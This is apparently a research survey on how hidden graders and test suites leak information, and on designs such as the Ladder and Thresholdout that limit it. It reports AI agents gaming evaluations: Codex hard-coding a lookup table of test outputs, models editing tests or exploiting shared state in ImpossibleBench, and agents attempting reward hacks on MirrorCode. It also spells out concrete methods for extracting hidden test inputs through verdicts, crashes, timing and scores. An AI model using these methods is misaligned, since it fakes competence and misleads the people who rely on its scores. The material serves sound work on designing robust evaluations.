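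GPT-4 answered only 200 sampled questions per benchmark, so its gain of 3.5 points on CommonSenseQA is seven questions. The comparison doesn't depend much on the sample, though, because the gain from guessing can be calculated from the number of options. Anyone who reports a gain from repeated submissions to a grader that replies right or wrong can calculate the same guessing baseline, and only the gain above it is evidence of better reasoning.

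In the revised version, Huang and colleagues recommend using outside feedback where it is available, such as unit tests that specify what a program should do. A programmer can have such tests before having a working program, whereas someone who already has the answer to a maths problem has little reason to ask a model for it.

Later results on self-correction without a label are more mixed. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) tested several methods on newer models. Self-Refine, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answer, raised average accuracy by 1 to 22 percentage points on all six benchmarks where the researchers tried it. Reflexion, which was designed to use external tools, lowered accuracy on five of six benchmarks when tested without them. Models trained to reason at length gained little from any of the methods. Huang and colleagues' finding that unaided revision makes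 answers worse therefore no longer holds in general, but their objection to using the true label to decide when to stop revising still applies.

### Students who guessed each step

People exploited step-by-step verdicts long before AI agents did. *Responding to Problem Behaviors in Cognitive Tutors* describes cognitive tutors, which are programs that teach school mathematics. They break each problem into steps and turn wrong answers red. Some students entered 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on until the tutor accepted a number, or clicked every box in a multiple-choice question.

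Baker, Corbett and colleagues (2004), in *Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom*, observed 70 students aged about 12 to 14 during a short unit on scatterplots. Students were "gaming the system" in 3% of the 563 observations, each 20 seconds long, and 24% of the students did so at least once. These figures include students who asked for hints quickly and repeatedly until the tutor gave them the answer, so systematic guessing alone was less common.

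After the unit, the students drew a scatterplot on paper from new data, a task much like a fresh target. The eight students who gamed most often averaged 44%, compared with 78% for those the observers never saw gaming. Part of this gap existed beforehand, since the frequent gamers had scored only 8% on a test before using the tutor, and the others 49%. A fairer comparison is with the 24 students who also started with low scores but were never seen gaming. They rose from 7% to 68%, finishing 24 points above the frequent gamers, although with only eight frequent gamers this gap could be due to chance (*p* = 0.10).

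Baker and colleagues suggest that students may game the steps they find hardest. If so, even a little guessing could greatly reduce what they learn. An agent might also guess on the steps it finds hardest. If it solves seven steps honestly and guesses the eighth, most of its transcript will look like normal work, and its score won't show that it couldn't solve the eighth.

As a partial defence, many tutors counted a skill as learned only if the student got the relevant steps right on the first try. The student could still learn from the red marks, but guessing until the tutor accepted a number earned no credit. A patient student could still get through, because the tutor eventually ran out of new problems and repeated old ones, and teachers sometimes moved students on so that they wouldn't fall too far behind.

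### Working out a rubric from its scores

A rubric lists marking criteria and gives each one a weight. Graders often use rubrics for work with no single right answer, such as a report or medical advice. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a standard way to turn a rubric into a score. A language-model judge decides whether the submission meets each criterion, and the score is the total weight of the criteria it meets divided by the total weight of all criteria.

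An agent that sees only this score can learn what earns points by changing one element at a time. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) states the principle for a similar scoring rule: leaving out a required element changes the total by exactly its weighted contribution. For example, suppose an agent has written a report on a factory accident and submits it six times:

| Version of the report | Score | Drop from the full draft |
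|---|---|---|
| Full draft | 0.80 | |
| Without the timeline | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| Without the cause | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| Without the cost estimate | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Without the witness quotes | 0.80 | 0 |
| Without the list of repairs | 0.60 | 0.20 |

The cause earns the most credit, and the quotes earn none. The drops add up to 0.80, the full draft's score, so the missing 0.20 must be for something the draft doesn't contain yet. The agent can look for it by adding new elements one at a time.

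Testing *n* elements this way takes *n* + 1 submissions. An agent can often use fewer by removing several elements at once. If the score doesn't change, none of them earns points.

An agent that knows the weight of each criterion can sometimes work out from a single score which criteria its submission met. Suppose five criteria have weights of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. A score of 13 out of 31 means that the submission met the criteria worth 1, 4 and 8, because no other combination adds up to 13. Equal weights are safer because the score then reveals only how many criteria the submission met. The agent can still identify which ones by comparing scores across submissions, as in the coin-weighing problem, but this takes more queries.

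Real rubrics are harder to infer than the one in this example. A language-model judge may give the same report different scores. If repeated scores have a standard deviation of 0.05, the agent has to submit each version about eight times before a drop of 0.05 reaches two standard errors, so it needs about 48 submissions instead of six. Elements can also affect each other, for instance if the cause makes no sense without the timeline. The agent can only test elements it thinks of, although a capable model can probably guess much of what a rubric for an accident report contains.

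Learning what a rubric rewards isn't always extraction, because it can also improve the agent's work. An agent that discovers that accident reports should include a cost estimate will write a better report next time. It becomes a problem when the agent adds whatever earns points and neglects everything else. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports that training on summed rubric points for medical consultations raised the coverage of the answers by 5 points but lowered their appropriateness by 28. Two judges that saw no rubric preferred the untrained model, one in about two-thirds of pairs and the other in nearly all. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites earlier work in which models wrote long evaluations of their own answers to fool the judge.

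No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how well an agent can infer a hidden rubric from its scores. Three pieces of research come close:

- Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, used 300 conversations in which a model tries to guess a hidden criterion, such as "include a metaphor", from replies of +1 or −1. However, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the conversations, and the researchers chose at random when the model in the story would discover the criterion. Their aim was to study how another model represents its own progress, so the conversations don't show how quickly a real agent would succeed.
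- *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) has a model turn an expert's scores and comments on short stories into a rubric with weights. This is rubric inference, but the researchers ask for it openly so that a weaker grader can imitate the expert. The model also sees the expert's full reasoning, which an agent under evaluation normally wouldn't.
- *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?* (2025) had GPT-4o investigate hidden systems, including equations with unknown weights, by choosing up to 50 queries. The problem is mathematically similar to finding the weights in a rubric, but none of the systems was a grader, and GPT-4o is now an old model.

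Until someone runs the experiment, designers should probably assume that agents can do this, because the method needs only subtraction and a few dozen submissions. If the grader returns a verdict on each criterion, the agent doesn't need even those. There can still be good reasons to give such detail. *Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) finds that critiques written with the rubric tend to help models fix far more of the requirements they failed.

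## Checking test suites that run the agent's code

A software test suite runs the submitted program on hidden inputs and checks the results. The agent can't read those inputs, but its program receives them, and the agent can write the program to behave differently depending on what they are. If the feedback reflects that behaviour, the agent can learn something about the hidden tests from each submission.

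### How a verdict can reveal a hidden input

Suppose a test's hidden input is a whole number from 1 to 1,000,000, and the agent already has a program that gives the right output. The agent changes the program so that it answers correctly if the input is above 500,000 and wrongly otherwise. A pass then means the number is in the upper half of the range. The agent halves the range with each submission and finds the number within 20 submissions.

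The blog post *fun with side channels* (2018) explains this method. Its author recalls a class in which nobody earned the extra credit for obtaining the grader's test cases. Most students thought of breaking into the server or having their programs copy the test cases somewhere else, which are both fairly easy to prevent.

Replying only "right" or "wrong" protects a hidden test input much less than it protects a stored answer. Guessing a 40-bit answer can take about a trillion submissions, but each submitted program can rule out half of the remaining candidates for a hidden input, so 40 submissions are enough to find a 40-bit input.

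A count of passed tests can reveal more. In BlindCoder, a puzzle from a 2020 security contest, players had to identify every hidden test case within 1,000 queries. CTFtime's *TSGCTF 2020 BlindCoder Writeup* describes submitting a function that is correct only for inputs that meet a chosen condition, so the score shows how many test cases meet it. Simple binary search took too many queries because each reply gave only 1 bit once a range contained a single test case, and the players needed about 1.5 bits per reply. The puzzle is another version of the coin-weighing problem, with test cases in place of coins.

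These methods work only on tests for which the agent can produce the right output. On any other test, the verdict is "fail" whatever the program does with the input. If the grader gives one verdict on the whole suite, the agent needs a program that passes every test before it can learn anything this way. By then it has little left to gain, unless the score also depends on speed.

The limit is much weaker when there are few possible outputs. Suppose 100 tests each expect yes or no, and the grader reports every verdict. A program that always prints "yes" reveals all 100 answers in one submission. The agent can then test 20 properties of the inputs, one per submission, choosing properties that about half of all inputs have. The chance that some pair of tests has the same 20 results is only about 0.5%, so the 22nd submission can almost always be a lookup table that passes all 100 tests without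 solving the problem. Forišek warns in *Security of Programming Contest Systems* that contestants who extract test data tend to be very successful on yes/no tasks.

Tests that share memory or files also weaken the limit. A program could record the input of a test it fails, then reveal it by deliberately passing or failing a later test it can solve. Forišek describes contest programs that saved results in a temporary file for later runs, though this was done to reduce running time. Starting every test in a clean environment prevents this.

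### Crashes, running time and printed output

A program can crash in a chosen way without solving anything, so a grader that reports the type of crash removes the limit. Forišek gives an example in which one submission reveals 7 bits of a hidden input. The program uses one of 32 amounts of memory and ends with a wrong answer, an abort, a timeout or a division by zero. If the grader reports both the memory use and how the program ended, it has 32 × 4 = 128 (2⁷) possible replies.

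The table shows how many submissions an agent needs to learn a 40-bit input from different kinds of feedback:

| What the grader reports | Submissions needed | Needs a right answer first? |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 40 | Yes |
| Which of four ways the program ended | 20 | No |
| The way it ended and the memory it used | 6 | No |
| Everything the program printed | 1 | No |

Running time can also reveal an input, because a program can be written to pause longer on some inputs than on others. *Hacking a ProgComp with Side Channels* describes a contest, Game of Codes, that hid each program's output, blocked the network and made the file system read-only. But its leaderboard showed how long each submission took, which was enough to recover information about the test inputs. The contest rewarded speed, and the fastest program looks up a stored answer instead of computing one.

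If the grader displays the program's output, the program can print its input. Artin_Zer0, a user of the contest site Codeforces, recommends this for debugging when a contestant's code fails on a test that the site doesn't show in full.

Contest organisers have responded by telling contestants less about their submissions. Under the *Contest Rules* of the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), contestants receive a score but no information about the test cases, their program's output or other details of its execution. For university courses, *Toward AI-Resilient Assessment in Computer Science Courses in an AI-Native World* (2026) recommends allowing a fixed number of queries and giving limited feedback, such as a coarse score band, without revealing hidden inputs, hidden outputs or errors on single cases. Forišek thinks that some types of contest can reduce this kind of leak but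 not eliminate it.

A program that runs in the same process as the grader may not need the feedback. *Security of Grading Systems* (Mareš, 2021) describes a task in which the program must guess a secret number with at most 20 questions. The program can copy the whole process, including the grader's count of questions, and ask its questions in the copy. It keeps the answers, but the count in the original process stays the same, so the limit has no effect. For interactive tasks like this one, Mareš recommends running the grader as a separate process outside the sandbox (the closed environment in which the program runs). The program sends its questions to that process and can't copy or reset the count. For tasks that only involve reading input and producing output, Mareš recommends checking the results outside the sandbox after the program has stopped.

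### How the Informatics Olympiad defines cheating

The IOI's rule on when learning about hidden tests becomes cheating closely matches the fresh-target test. Łącki (2022), in *ISC procedures and policies*, quotes the 2021 rule, which forbids extracting test data through the feedback system and building a solution around it. The rule applies only if the solution would pass significantly fewer tests in an equivalent set, such as one generated from a different random seed.

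Under this rule, contestants may extract some information if they use it to write a general solution. For example, they may add assertions, which crash the program when a condition fails. An assertion that stops the program if a list is empty reveals whether the list in the hidden test is empty, just as a deliberate crash would. The contestant can use this to handle empty lists properly or to recognise one particular test, and the submission with the assertion looks the same in both cases.

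The final program is better evidence. Łącki's example of highly suspicious code checks whether a list has exactly 31,337 elements and whether the third is 42. Nothing in the problem would explain such a check, so it is probably there to recognise a single test. Contestants are still allowed to submit a program they know fails on many valid inputs, as long as they didn't use the test data to choose those inputs.

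### From failure messages to lookup tables

A message like "expected X, got Y" reveals both the input and the right output, which together make one entry in a lookup table. *Automated Generation of Computer Graded Unit Testing-Based Programming Assessments for Education* (2019) describes a teaching tool that gives such messages. In its example, a learner's code passes 2 of 14 tests, and the tool reports that the code returned 10 for the input (10, 5) instead of the expected 5.

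This helps an honest learner, who can trace the code on that input, find the mistake and check the correction before submitting again. But an agent could store the answer 5 for that input and resubmit. If each failure reveals a new case, the agent can collect the answers to all 12 failed tests from 12 messages and pass all 14 tests on its 13th submission, even if it never works out that the exercise is about subtraction. The tool's designers also included a message linked to the exercise's wording, hoping to discourage learners from changing their code just to pass the failed test.

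*SpecBench* describes an extreme example of a lookup table, although the agent built it from visible tests instead of failure messages. OpenAI's coding agent Codex was asked to write a compiler for the C programming language and was given 46 visible tests. It ran the test programs through GCC, an existing compiler, and saved their outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" recognised each test program and produced code that printed the stored output. An agent that had extracted hidden inputs could use the same method to find the expected outputs.

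| Submission on the C compiler task | Visible tests passed | Held-out tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table (2,900 lines) | 97% | 0% |
| Genuine compiler (7,900 lines) | 53% | 43% |

The lookup table and the working compiler came from the same run. The search procedure around the agent compared versions by their visible scores, so it chose the table. Selecting by visible score can reward a lookup table even if most of the agent's attempts are honest.

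Deliberate exploits like this were rare across *SpecBench*'s 30 tasks. More often, agents wrote features that worked separately but not together. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, because its grouping feature couldn't use columns created by its joining feature. The largest gaps between visible and held-out pass rates also grew with the size of the task. For each tenfold increase in the length of the reference program, the 90th percentile of the gap rose by about 27 percentage points, though length explained only about a fifth of the variation.

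These gaps are poor evidence of extraction, because the held-out tests are harder: they combine features that the visible tests check one at a time. A fresh-target test would draw both sets from the same source. *SpecBench* also tested a compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision with a different test suite. The compiler passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. It did worse on the held-out tests mostly because it accepted invalid programs. Extraction can't explain that gap, because nobody had tuned the compiler to *SpecBench*.

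Showing the agent additional tests that combined features reduced the gap on the database task from 35 points to 9, but increased it by 25 points on the C compiler task.

### Hiding the tests and allowing resubmission

*ImpossibleBench* (2025) measures how often agents cheat when the tests contradict the instructions. It takes real coding tasks and changes a test so that no correct program can pass, for example by requiring a function that identifies primes to reject 7. Agents are told to follow the written specification, so every pass counts as cheating.

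Some tasks have one wrong expected value, which a lookup table can satisfy. Others require two different outputs for the same input, which a simple table can't provide. Models passed some of these by editing the tests or by creating objects that counted as equal to any text. Other models counted how often the tests called a function and changed its output on the second call. The same kind of shared state could also carry information from one hidden test to another.

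The researchers then varied the agents' access to tests and feedback on software-repair tasks:

| Change | Effect on cheating | Effect on honest work |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the tests | Fell to near zero | Lower scores |
| Let agents read the tests but not edit them | Stopped edits but not special cases | Scores recovered |
| Allow several submissions with feedback | Rose from 33% to 38% | Rose from 80% to 83% |
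| Let agents stop and report a faulty task | Fell from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3 | Slightly lower scores |

Reporting a faulty task helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1. The figures for resubmission are averages over all the models, and both changes are small. *ImpossibleBench* suggests that agents may be more inclined to cheat after honest attempts fail. The agents could read the tests in that experiment, so they didn't need the feedback to learn what the tests required.

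The result for hidden tests is more relevant to extraction and is encouraging, but the benchmark allowed at most ten submissions, while the agent in the cylinder case made more than 400. The models tested are also from 2025, and newer ones may learn better from feedback. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol built exploits into its intermediate submissions, which suggests that at least one newer model will try to extract hidden tests.

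In *ImpossibleBench*, models cheated more often on the impossible versions of easy tasks than on those of difficult ones. This may be because an agent has to understand a large program before it can find a shortcut. An evaluator shouldn't assume that an easy task is safe, particularly if one of its tests might be wrong.

### Passing a weak test suite by repeated attempts

An agent can also pass with a flawed program by making many independent attempts until the tests miss a mistake. This isn't extraction, because the agent learns nothing about the tests and uses the verdict only to decide when to stop. Forišek pointed out in *On the Suitability of Programming Tasks for Automated Evaluation* (2006) that contest tests often fail to catch every flawed program. Language models have made this problem more pressing because they make it easy to generate many attempts.

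In *Inference Scaling fLaws*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured how often wrong programs pass the tests in HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming tasks. They drew many solutions from each model, kept those that passed the original tests, and ran them on much larger test suites. Weaker models produced more wrong programs that passed the original tests.

Repeated attempts can't raise accuracy above a limit set by the tests. Suppose that out of 100 attempts at a task, 30 are right and pass, 10 are wrong but pass, and 60 fail. Of the 40 that pass, 75% are right. If the model keeps trying until something passes, its answer will be right 75% of the time, however many attempts it makes. In some cases, a weaker model with unlimited attempts couldn't match the accuracy of a single attempt by a stronger one.

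More attempts can do harm if a hidden bug outweighs the value of a correct program. In the example, if a correct program earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 4, each accepted program is worth 0.75 − 0.25 × 4 = −0.25 points on average, so it would be better not to try. When Stroebl and colleagues used the same values, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they compared. Easy tasks are solved within a few attempts, and the harder ones that remain are more likely to produce wrong programs that pass. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact numbers are out of date, but the ceiling applies to any model and any imperfect test suite.

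New tests can help distinguish a lucky pass from extraction. A lookup table of extracted answers fails on new tests even if they are no more thorough than the old ones. A wrong program that passed because the tests never check negative numbers will probably pass a new set with the same omission, so a more thorough suite is needed to expose it. But some lucky programs will also fail an equally weak new set, because choosing from many attempts favours programs that happen to suit the original tests.

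### How MirrorCode protects its hidden tests

Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* includes 25 existing programs for agents to rebuild, each with hundreds or thousands of tests. The agent's version must produce exactly the same output as the original, including error messages. MirrorCode now has several defences against extraction and other kinds of cheating.

| Measure | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| The agent's scoring tool runs only visible tests | Learning about hidden tests from verdicts, crashes or timing |
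| About 34% of tests, on average, are held out | Getting full marks with a table of visible test cases |
| Scoring takes place in a separate sandbox without the original program | Submitting a program that calls the original |
| The grader compares recorded outputs outside that sandbox | Interfering with the comparison |
| The agent can run the original but can't read its code | Copying or translating the source code |
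| The agent has no internet access | Downloading the source code |

The scoring tool is the main defence against extraction. The agent can call it as often as it likes, but the hidden tests don't run until the work is over. Until then, the only possible reply about those tests is no reply, so *m* equals 1 in the counting bound, and even 1,000 calls don't improve the agent's chance of identifying them. Epoch AI doesn't need to find and block every side channel in the tool's replies, because the visible tests contain nothing secret.

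When some tests are hidden, a perfect lookup table of the visible tests' answers passes only about 66% of the suite. Epoch AI counts a task as solved only if the program passes every test, so the table gets no credit. This rule can also reject very good work. The best AI-written versions of gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit, passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests and still count as failures.

Comparing outputs outside the sandbox guards against a trick that Forišek reports from a programming contest. A contestant's program created a fake version of the tool that compared the program's output with the correct output. The fake tool copied the correct output into the contestant's file, reported a match and deleted itself.

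The agent can still learn a lot by running the original program, which the rules allow. For example, it can run the program on an empty file to see what happens. It can also write thousands of its own tests and use the original to get the right outputs. None of this reveals which inputs the held-out tests use. A table of stored outputs would work only for inputs the agent had tried.

Access to the original also makes it fairer to withhold the hidden tests, because an honest agent can check its work without them. Most programming tasks have no such reference, so hiding the tests may deprive the agent of information it can't get elsewhere. That may be why hiding tests lowered honest scores in *ImpossibleBench*.

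Epoch AI also told agents to get a high score by cheating, and none succeeded with the current set-up. This is stronger evidence than a lack of cheating in ordinary runs, because these agents were looking for weaknesses. In the early version, by contrast, Claude Opus 4.6 attempted to reward hack in about 80% of runs, though that figure includes failed attempts. A more capable agent might still find a weakness in the current set-up that these agents missed.

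None of these measures can stop a model from remembering the original program's source code, which it has probably seen in training because the targets are open-source programs. Epoch AI screened for memorisation and found that models rebuilt some programs they showed no sign of having memorised, and failed on others they did show signs of having memorised. Memorisation therefore doesn't seem to explain most of the results, but Epoch AI can't rule out that it contributed.

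## Choosing how much the grader reports

MirrorCode can withhold all feedback on its hidden tests because the agent can check its work against the original program. Most agents have no such reference, so the evaluator must decide how much detail to put in each reply. The table compares six options for a hidden set of 1,000 yes/no labels.

| The grader reports | What an agent can extract | What an honest agent loses |
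|---|---|---|
| The error on each case | Every label in one query | Nothing |
| Right or wrong for each case | Every label in one query | The size of each error |
| One exact total | Every label in about 250 queries | Which cases failed |
| A total rounded to 0.01 | Every label in about 1,010 queries | Improvements of less than about 0.01 |
| The best score so far, updated only after a clear improvement | Little more than a few lucky guesses | Small improvements, and any sign that a change made things worse |
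| A total with random noise | A better guess at each label with every query | Small improvements, and certainty about larger ones |

When the answers are numbers, the first two rows differ because reporting the error on each case reveals a hidden number within two queries, while a verdict of "wrong" rules out only one guess. For labels, replacing the separate verdicts with one total makes the largest difference.

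Giving the agent less feedback doesn't have to reduce what the evaluator learns, because the evaluator can still record everything the grader withholds. *EdgeBench* scores each agent's work at fixed intervals with the hidden judge and doesn't show the agent those results.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's Ladder displays only the best score so far. It works as follows:

1. Choose a step size η, such as 0.02.
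2. Compute each submission's exact score, but don't show it to the agent.
3. If the score beats the displayed best by more than η, round it to the nearest multiple of η and display it as the new best. The first submission always counts as an improvement.
4. Otherwise, display the old best again.

If four submissions score 0.803, 0.812, 0.825 and 0.790, the agent sees 0.80, 0.80, 0.82 and 0.82.

Blum and Hardt measure the error as the gap between the displayed score and the true accuracy of the best submission so far, where true accuracy means accuracy on the whole population that the hidden cases came from. For *k* submissions, *n* hidden cases and a well-chosen η, the error is very likely to be at most of order

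(log(*kn*) / *n*)^(1/3).

This grows very slowly with the number of submissions. On an ordinary leaderboard, the boosting attack combines random submissions that happened to score well, and can produce an error of order √(*k*/*n*).

The proof is another counting argument. The displayed score can't exceed 1 and rises by at least η each time, so it can rise only about 1/η times. A list of when it rose, and to what value, describes the whole transcript in at most (1/η + 2) × log₂(4*k*/η) bits. Each possible transcript leads to one next submission, and a submission fixed in advance usually scores about as well on the hidden cases as on the population. If there are few enough possible transcripts, this is likely to hold for all of their submissions at once. A smaller η makes the displayed score more precise but allows more transcripts, and the cube root comes from balancing precision against the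 number of transcripts.

The boosting attack fails against the Ladder because it needs many lists of labels that are each slightly better than chance. The agent sees the previous best score after nearly every list, so it can't tell the slightly lucky lists from the rest. Each new record also makes the next one less likely by a constant factor, so *k* random lists set only about log *k* records. Blum and Hardt tested this with 4,000 labels and a version of the attack that combined only the lists that set records. The displayed score stayed within the range expected from the luckiest of *k* random lists.

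Honest contestants seem to lose little under the Ladder. When Blum and Hardt used it to recompute the leaderboard of the Kaggle photo-quality competition, only a few places in the top ten changed, and the differences weren't statistically significant.

### An example with 1,000 test cases and 200 queries

Suppose the 1,000 hidden labels are like coin flips, so no method can predict them better than chance, which is 50%. An agent sends 200 queries and then makes a final submission. The table shows the approximate score a simple attack achieves on the hidden labels. On fresh cases, each of these submissions would score about 50%.

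| Feedback | Attack | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Exact total | Coin weighing | 83% |
| Total rounded to 0.01 | Weighted vote of random lists | 67% |
| Exact total plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 | Weighted vote of random lists | 61% |
| Ladder with a step of 0.02 | Random changes to the best list | 56% |

If the grader reports exact totals, the agent uses one query as a baseline and 199 to count the labels equal to 1 in overlapping groups. This identifies about 650 labels, and the agent guesses the other 350, getting about half of them right.

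Rounding makes the coin-weighing design unreliable because the agent knows each count only to the nearest ten. The agent can instead submit 200 random lists and take a weighted vote on each label. Lists that score further from 50% get more weight, and lists that score below 50% count as votes for the opposite labels. Rounding hardly affects this attack because it changes a score by at most half a percentage point, while random lists typically score about 1.6 points above or below 50%.

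Noise of two points has more effect, but only if the agent can't average it out. If the grader draws new noise each time, averaging the scores from 25 submissions of the same list reduces the noise by a factor of five. Reusing the same noise for identical submissions prevents this.

With the Ladder, the agent gets to about 56% by changing part of its best list and keeping any change that raises the displayed score. This is little better than the luckiest of its 200 random lists, which would score about 54%.

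These are simple attacks, and a cleverer agent might do better. The Ladder's formal guarantee is weak with so few hidden cases. Using the constants from Blum and Hardt's proof and the best choice of η, it ensures only that the displayed score is within about 34 percentage points of the true score, with 95% confidence. Guaranteeing that it is within 5 points would take about 300,000 hidden cases.

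The Ladder can also hide a useful improvement. Suppose an honest agent's new program fixes 20 of the 1,000 cases and breaks 10. If fixes and breaks were equally likely, 20 or more of those 30 cases would be fixes only about 5% of the time, so the change probably helped. But the score rises by only 0.01, so a Ladder with a step of 0.02 won't show the improvement, and the agent may discard a good change.

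### Where the Ladder gives less protection

Blum and Hardt also describe a Ladder with no step size to choose. It shows a new score if the improvement exceeds *s*/√*n*, where *s* is the standard deviation of the case-by-case differences between the new submission and the best one. If the new submission changes the result on *d* cases, it needs a net gain of more than about √*d* cases. In the example with 30 changed cases, that is about 5.5, so the agent would see its gain of 10.

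A dishonest agent benefits from the lower bar too. It can randomly change a few labels at a time and keep the changes that raise the reported score. By a rough calculation, this would reach about 60% after 200 queries. Blum and Hardt call their use of the significance test primarily heuristic, because the test assumes that a submission doesn't depend on the hidden labels. A fixed step is therefore safer when extraction is the main concern.

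Several agents working together can also weaken the Ladder. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of hidden cases needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant holds. A team of agents that share results is much like one participant with several accounts. Running one Ladder for the whole team avoids the problem.

Graders that report several scores are harder to protect. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, study benchmarks on which users can weight the criteria differently. Each weighting has its own best submission, so many more submissions can set a record under at least one weighting. Allouah and Duchi prove that the number of test cases needed in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of criteria, until it reaches the order of √*k* needed to answer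 *k* general adaptive queries. This holds even if the grader only names an approximate winner.

Allouah and Duchi also attacked four language-model benchmarks, using up to 32,768 submissions. For each submission, they randomly assigned every prompt to one of two models, then they combined the choices that had scored well into a final submission. They counted it as a false winner if it ranked first on the reused half of the data but not on the held-out half. When feedback was limited to new records in the total score, false winners occurred in 48.5% of trials on average. The rate was 95.2% when feedback covered each task separately and was withheld only if an earlier submission was at least as good on every task and better on one.

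Requiring a clear margin lowered the rate of false winners. On HELM Capabilities, one of the benchmarks, a margin of half a percentage point reduced the rate to 8.4% when the grader reported a single total, but only to 66.8% when it reported separate task scores. Larger margins reduced the rate further but also hid real improvements.

### Thresholdout and differential privacy

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, propose a different method, Thresholdout. The evaluator gives the agent a set of visible cases from the same source as the hidden ones, and the agent submits a program that can run on both. The grader then does the following:

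1. Start with a threshold *T*, a noise level σ and a budget *B*.
2. Score each submission on the visible cases and on the hidden cases.
3. If the scores differ by less than *T*, adjusted by a little random noise, report the visible score.
4. If they differ by more, report the hidden score with noise added, and reduce the budget by 1.
5. When the budget reaches zero, stop replying.

For example, if a program passes 92% of the visible cases and 91% of the hidden ones, the grader reports 92%. The agent could have computed that number itself, so it learns only that the two scores are close. A program that stores the visible answers might pass 97% of the visible cases and 60% of the hidden ones. The grader then reports about 60% and reduces the budget by 1.

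Dwork and colleagues tested this on data whose attributes had no relation to the label. The visible and hidden sets each had 10,000 cases, and each case had 10,000 random attributes and a coin-flip label. An analyst selected the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then built a classifier from the 500 strongest. The classifier scored over 63% on the reused hidden set, although its true accuracy was 50%. With Thresholdout and a threshold of 0.04, the analyst got a valid estimate and didn't overfit the hidden set. In a second experiment, 20 of the attributes were correlated with the label, and the analyst still found a good classifier using Thresholdout.

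The guarantee comes from differential privacy, a standard originally designed to protect people's records in a database. A method meets it if replacing any one record changes the probability of every possible output by at most a factor of e^ε, for some small ε. For a grader, the records are the hidden cases. If no single case has much influence on the replies, the agent can't learn much about that case from them. Further calculation by the agent can't weaken this protection. For Thresholdout,

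ε = 2*B* / (σ*n*).

With a budget of 10, a noise level of 0.01 and 10,000 hidden cases, ε is 0.2, so replacing one case changes the probability of any transcript by at most 22%. With 1,000 cases, ε is 2 and the probability can change by a factor of up to 7.4, which is much weaker protection.

The number of queries doesn't appear in the formula, because only replies that reveal a gap use up the budget. An agent can make a very large number of queries as long as its programs generalise. But an honest agent that accidentally overfits ten times also exhausts a budget of ten and gets no more feedback.

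Thresholdout's formal guarantee requires even more hidden cases than the Ladder's. The formula in the proof calls for about 1.5 million hidden cases to keep every reply within 10 percentage points of the truth over 200 queries, with 95% confidence and a budget of just one. Dwork and colleagues say the proof's parameter values aren't meant for direct use, and the lower values they used in their experiments still prevented overfitting.

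The method also can't handle an agent that submits only a list of answers to the hidden cases, which has no visible score. Dwork and colleagues' SparseValidate may suit those tasks better. It answers yes/no questions about the hidden set, such as "is the accuracy below 80%?", and stops after a fixed number of yeses. It adds no noise, and its guarantee comes from counting transcripts, as with the Ladder.

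### Why no efficient method can answer every query

A better algorithm can't remove these limits entirely. Consider a grader that holds *n* cases and must estimate what share of the population has any property the analyst names. A submission's accuracy is one such share. *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (Hardt and Ullman, 2014) proves that no computationally efficient grader can keep its answers accurate for much more than *n*³ adaptive queries. *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2014) lowers the limit to order *n*². Efficient methods based on differential privacy can already answer about that many queries accurately, so there is little room for improvement.

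Both proofs describe an analyst who knows the population and works out which cases the grader holds. The technique comes from protecting films against piracy. A studio marks each buyer's copy with a different pattern, so it can trace a pirated copy to at least one of the people who made it, even if they combined their copies. In the proofs, the hidden cases correspond to the pirates, and the grader's replies correspond to the pirated copy.

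Hardt and Ullman's analyst uses about *n*² queries to identify one hidden case, excludes it from later queries, and starts again. Identifying nearly all *n* cases this way takes about *n*³ queries. Steinke and Ullman's analyst excludes each case as soon as it is identified and continues without starting again, which identifies almost all of the cases in about *n*² queries altogether. The analyst can then choose a question on which the hidden cases are unrepresentative, so that the grader answers it wrongly.

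The results assume, as most cryptography does, that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The analyst uses encryption to hide from the grader how a question applies to cases the grader doesn't hold. The cases must also have enough attributes that the grader can't cover every possible combination. A grader with unlimited computing power can answer far more queries, unless the number of attributes is around *n*².

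For 1,000 hidden cases, *n*² is a million, so these limits probably don't matter for an agent with a few hundred queries. They could matter for a grader used in training, which may score millions of responses. The Ladder avoids them because it only has to estimate the best score so far, not score every submission accurately.

### Whether these defences are necessary

Machine-learning contests have reused hidden test sets for years, apparently without much harm. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) examined over 100 Kaggle competitions, comparing the public ranking, which contestants could check repeatedly, with the final ranking on a separate test set used only once. It found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

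Research on image recognition supports the same conclusion. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) reviews studies that collected new test images for two widely used benchmarks. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15% on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14% on ImageNet, mostly because the new images differed from the old ones rather than because researchers had overfitted to the old test sets.

Blum and Hardt offer a possible explanation. If people use the hidden set only to check whether their latest model is clearly better than their previous best, they are in effect running the Ladder themselves.

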